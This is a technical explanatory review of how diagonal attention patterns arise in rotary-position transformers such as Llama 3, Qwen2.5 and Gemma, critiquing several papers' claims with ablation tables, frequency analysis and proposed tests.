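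In some heads, only the queries are nearly uniform. In head 13 of Qwen2.5's layer 13, one direction accounts for 95% of the queries' squared size but only 70% of the keys'. The diagonal is still strong because variation spread over many directions adds little to any one dot product. If the remaining 30% of the keys' squared size were spread evenly over 31 directions, it would typically change a score by at most 12% of the largest value the common part can produce.

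Even when the scores are exactly Toeplitz, the attention weights are not, because the softmax covers more keys for later tokens. If the score on the bright diagonal is 9 higher than every other score in its row, the diagonal gets 99% of the attention at position 100 but only 57% at position 6,000. The Toeplitz fit is therefore more informative for scores than for weights.

The researchers found two reasons for the near-identical queries and keys in layer 0. In Gemma and Llama 3, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, all making a similar angle with one axis, and the query and key weights amplify that axis. In Qwen2.5, the bias vectors, which are the same for every token, outweigh the part that depends on the token. Both conditions normally come from training, since embeddings start as random vectors without a common axis and biases usually start at zero.

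### Which frequencies form the diagonal

A narrow diagonal needs slices that rotate fast enough to distinguish one offset from the next. If a slice with amplitude A and frequency ω is perfectly aligned at some offset, its contribution one step away is lower by

A(1 − cos ω)

When a rotary slice with amplitude A peaks at one token, its contribution to the attention score is lower at the next token by A(1 − cos θ), where θ is the slice's frequency in radians per token. The drop is 0.46A for a frequency of 1, 0.005A for 0.1 and 0.00005A for 0.01, so slow slices would need very large amplitudes to pick out a single token.

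To test which frequencies matter, the researchers divided them into high, medium and low bands. In each test, they left about a tenth of all slices unrotated, all from the same band. In a head with nearly identical queries and keys, an unrotated slice adds about the same amount to every score in a row, so it has little effect on the softmax. The table gives some of the results at offset 1.

| Head | Original score | High-frequency slices unrotated | Medium | Low |
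|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, layer 0, head 2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5, layer 13, head 13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma, layer 19, head 13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The first three rows fit the calculation, but the last does not. Its three modified scores nearly match one another but differ from the original, as they do in eight of Gemma's twelve entries. Slow slices should hardly matter at such short offsets, so the recalculation itself may have differed from the original run. Recalculating the scores without removing anything would show whether it did. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 don't have this problem.

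### Diagonals far from the main one

The study also found diagonals at offsets between 500 and 5,000 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using a much lower threshold of 0.001. The paper describes this as five times the weight under uniform attention, which it takes to be 1/5,000. But earlier tokens have fewer keys to attend to, so the average weight under uniform attention is higher. At offset 937, where one of the paper's examples lies, that average is 0.00037, so the threshold is less than three times as high.

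Some of these diagonals may be echoes of a diagonal close to the main one. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such echoes "ghost" sub-diagonals and proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, the scores at infinitely many offsets come arbitrarily close to the highest score. The proof allows unlimited distances, but echoes can also appear at short offsets. The slice with frequency 1 completes 7.003 turns in 44 tokens, so if its contribution peaks at offset 1, it peaks again almost exactly at offset 45. Slices with other frequencies are out of phase by then, which weakens the echo but may not remove it.

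Du and colleagues found many such diagonals in a head of Qwen3-8B that attends mainly to the previous token. When they limited each slice to distances within its first full turn, the distant diagonals disappeared. Applying this limit throughout the model raised its score on HELMET, a set of long-text tests, from 35.7 to 40.0. Each slice's contribution beyond its first turn, including the distant diagonals, therefore seems unnecessary.

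Qwen2.5 may also have echoes. All three heads that *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* uses to illustrate large offsets are also on its list for offset 1, which includes only about one in nine of the model's heads. An echo has a mixed origin, because the weights produce the first peak and the frequencies determine where it recurs. But limiting the slices to one turn can't prove that a distant diagonal is an echo, because this would also remove a useful diagonal at offset 937 made of fast slices.

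### Input-independent patterns and built-in patterns

The paper concludes from the random prompts that the diagonals are "intrinsic to the model architecture", but those prompts changed only the tokens, not the trained weights. A diagonal that persists in this test is input-independent, meaning it doesn't rely on particular words. To be built-in, it would also have to persist when the weights change. An untrained rotary head with small random weights has almost uniform attention, so it falls far below the threshold.

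The paper also says that the frequencies entirely determine the pattern, but all heads in a model have the same frequencies, yet their diagonals lie at different offsets and many heads have none. In layer 0 of Llama 3, heads 0 and 2 also share their keys, so only their query weights can account for the difference in their attention. Head 2 gives 56% of its attention to the previous token and 17% to the one before that. Head 0 gives 18%, 16% and 11% to the tokens two, three and four places back.

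The paper's theorem describes a diagonal that training produces. It concerns a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, which learns from prompts containing examples of a linear function. Each input x is followed by its value y, and the prompt ends with a new input. To predict the new input's value, the model has to connect each y with the x just before it.

The first layer's query weights start at zero, so every token initially attends equally to all permitted positions. By the theorem, gradient descent moves nearly all of this attention to the previous token. The second layer then learns to find examples that match the new input. This shows that training can find suitable weights, which is a stronger result than showing that they exist. The offset in this model comes from the training data. The researchers add that if x and y were further apart in the data, the same argument would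 produce a diagonal at that larger offset.

The proof simplifies training considerably. The key, value and output weights are fixed, the two layers train one after the other, and all embeddings contain the same common vector. It also assumes that the sum of cosines over the frequencies that handle position is close to a spike:

Σ cos(ω_m Δ) ≈ C₁ + C₂ at Δ = 0, and ≈ C₂ at every other distance

The error may not exceed L · C₁/N, where N is the length of the text and L is a constant. The researchers plotted this sum for the most active frequencies in the three models and found a spike in each.

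The plots support the general shape, but the required precision is impossible for long texts. For N positions, the matrix of these sums has rank at most d, the number of rotated dimensions, while the matrix for a perfect spike has rank at least N − 1. In the many directions where the actual matrix is zero, the errors must cancel C₁ completely, so when N is much larger than d, at least one error must be about C₁/√N or larger. With 6,000 tokens and 128 dimensions, that is 1.3% of C₁, so L must be at least 77, and it must grow with the square root of the text's length. The theorem assumes that L is constant and that texts are much longer than d, but these assumptions can't both hold as texts grow.

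In real heads, the peak doesn't have to be a perfect spike, as long as it exceeds the other scores by enough to make up for the number of other scores. With 6,000 tokens, a lead of about 9 gives the peak half of the attention.

### How Gemma 7B uses its frequencies

Training also determines how much each frequency contributes. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's query and key vectors have their largest norms in the low-frequency slices. Its value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, have no such pattern, so the rotation probably causes the preference. The pattern in the queries was very similar for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, so this learned preference also depends little on the input.

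A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that a slice's rotation speed matters more than its place in the list. Llama's base is 50 times larger than Gemma's, so most of its slices rotate more slowly. The region of long queries and keys starts about 80% of the way through Gemma's list and about 63% of the way through Llama's, but the rotation frequencies at those points are similar, about 0.0006 and 0.0003.

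Some heads in Gemma depend mainly on the highest frequencies instead. In the first layer, Barbero and colleagues identify head 5, where each token attends to itself, and head 8, where each token attends to the previous one. (These are probably heads 4 and 7 in the slash-pattern study, which numbers heads from zero.) The preference for low frequencies is an average over all heads, so these exceptions don't contradict it.

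Barbero and colleagues compared these heads' scores with the highest possible for vectors of the same lengths. For the tokens they list, head 5's scores with the current token were mostly 70% to 81% of the maximum, so its queries and keys are well aligned. Head 8's scores with the previous token reached only 18% to 45%. The paper calls Gemma's solution "strikingly similar" to its ideal construction, in which the keys equal the queries if the head attends to the current token, and equal the queries rotated forward by one step if it attends to the previous one. Head 5 is closer to its ideal than head 8. Still, head 8's score for the previous token was at least 10 higher than for the current one, which gives the previous token more than 20,000 times the weight.

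They also prove that a single head without position encoding can't produce either diagonal. If a text consists of a start symbol followed by the same word twice, the last query has the same score with both copies of the word, so neither can get more than half of the attention. The proof assumes that the two copies have identical vectors, as they do in the first layer. RoPE makes the diagonals possible, but the weights still have to produce them.

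Another head in Gemma has a learned diagonal that depends on the text. The head attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start symbol. Before rotation, a slice with a frequency of about 0.0002 adds about 1.6 to scores with the start symbol and subtracts about 5.3 from scores with other tokens. The fast slices pick out the previous position. In a heatmap, the line below the main diagonal has gaps wherever the previous token is not an apostrophe, and most of the line would disappear if the input were random tokens.

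### Comparing trained heads with random matrices

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looks for traces of position handling in the weights. For each head, Li multiplies the query and key weight matrices and computes the eigenvalues of the product. Eigenvalues with a large imaginary part indicate that the product rotates vectors as well as stretching them. The main measure is the total size of the imaginary parts divided by the total size of the eigenvalues. Random matrices with the same singular values as GPT-2's heads average 0.61 on this measure.

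Li compared the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models with the other heads in the same model:

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned table | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned table | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned table | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary, a quarter of the dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, a quarter of the dimensions | 85 |
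| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, all dimensions | 79 |

The random baseline suggests that training did not add rotation to the previous-token heads of the rotary models. These heads are near 0.61, like random matrices, while the median for all heads in these models is only 0.40 to 0.45. The previous-token heads stand out because the other heads lost most of their rotation.

Checkpoints from the training of two Pythia models support this account. All heads start at the random baseline. The rotary signature becomes established when the previous-token behaviour appears, not earlier, so we can't use it to predict which heads will attend to the previous token. The decline in the typical head comes afterwards.

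Li also removed the rotary phases from one previous-token head in each of the three rotary models. This eliminated induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, which depends on such heads. Without phases, only the cosine terms remain, so the score is the same for Δ and −Δ. If a slice with frequency 1 had its peak at offset 1, the remaining wave is cos(1) · cos(Δ), which is 0.54 at offset 0 and 0.29 at offset 1, so the current token now scores higher than the previous one. The same happens in every slower slice, by a smaller margin.

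Removing a component from a trained model can show that the model uses it, but not that the task requires it. When Li trained small two-layer models with penalties on the phases or on other parts of the weights, the models still learned induction, but later. The phases are one of the solutions that training can find in a rotary model.

The comparison between schemes covers only seven models, three rotary and four others. The probability of such a clean separation by chance is 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest value possible with groups of this size. Two of the three rotary models are Pythias, which share much of their design, and only one model uses ALiBi. The checkpoint results come only from Pythia.

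### One early head that handles position

Gu and colleagues argue that a pattern they found in a trained rotary model is inherent in the way RoPE multiplies content by position, which resembles the "intrinsic" claim about diagonals. They trained six-layer transformers to identify two special words in a random sequence and classify the distance between them. The rotary model learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy of the six position schemes they compared. When they removed one head at a time, removing a particular head in the first layer lowered the rotary model's accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other had almost no effect. They call this reliance on one head the "single-head deposit pattern."

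The formula treats all heads alike, so it can't by itself determine which one will end up handling position. Gu and colleagues also report that the pattern appears only in tasks that closely link content and position, whereas a built-in pattern would not depend on the task. Their results better fit the weaker claim that training with RoPE tends to concentrate position handling in one head when the task requires it. They similarly call the pattern a training bias.

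This tendency may not carry over to large language models. At offset 1, the slash-pattern study found six heads above its threshold in layer 0 of Gemma, seven in Qwen2.5 and eight in Llama 3. Both findings could be true, because a head can attend to the previous token without being essential. Removing heads one at a time can also miss two heads that do the same work, because removing either one may have little effect.

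### Deciding what to call a diagonal

Each test below changes one thing. The first two determine what to call the diagonal, and the others help explain how it arises.

1. Keep the trained weights and replace the text with random tokens. If the diagonal survives, it is input-independent. If it fades, it probably depends on content.
2. Keep the architecture and the text, and replace the weights with several sets of random ones. A diagonal that appears every time comes from the formula or the mask, and removing the mask tells the two apart. If it appears only with trained weights, it is learned, even if it passed the first test.
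3. Keep the head's average query and average key fixed and vary only the distance. A peak at the diagonal's offset means that the trained amplitudes and phases can produce it without help from particular words.
4. Remove the phases, or leave the fast slices unrotated, and compare the result with a recalculation that removes nothing. If the diagonal collapses, the head relies on rotation, but this doesn't make the diagonal built-in.
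5. If the diagonal is far from the main one, limit each slice to its first full turn. If it disappears while a nearer diagonal remains, it may be an echo of the nearer one.
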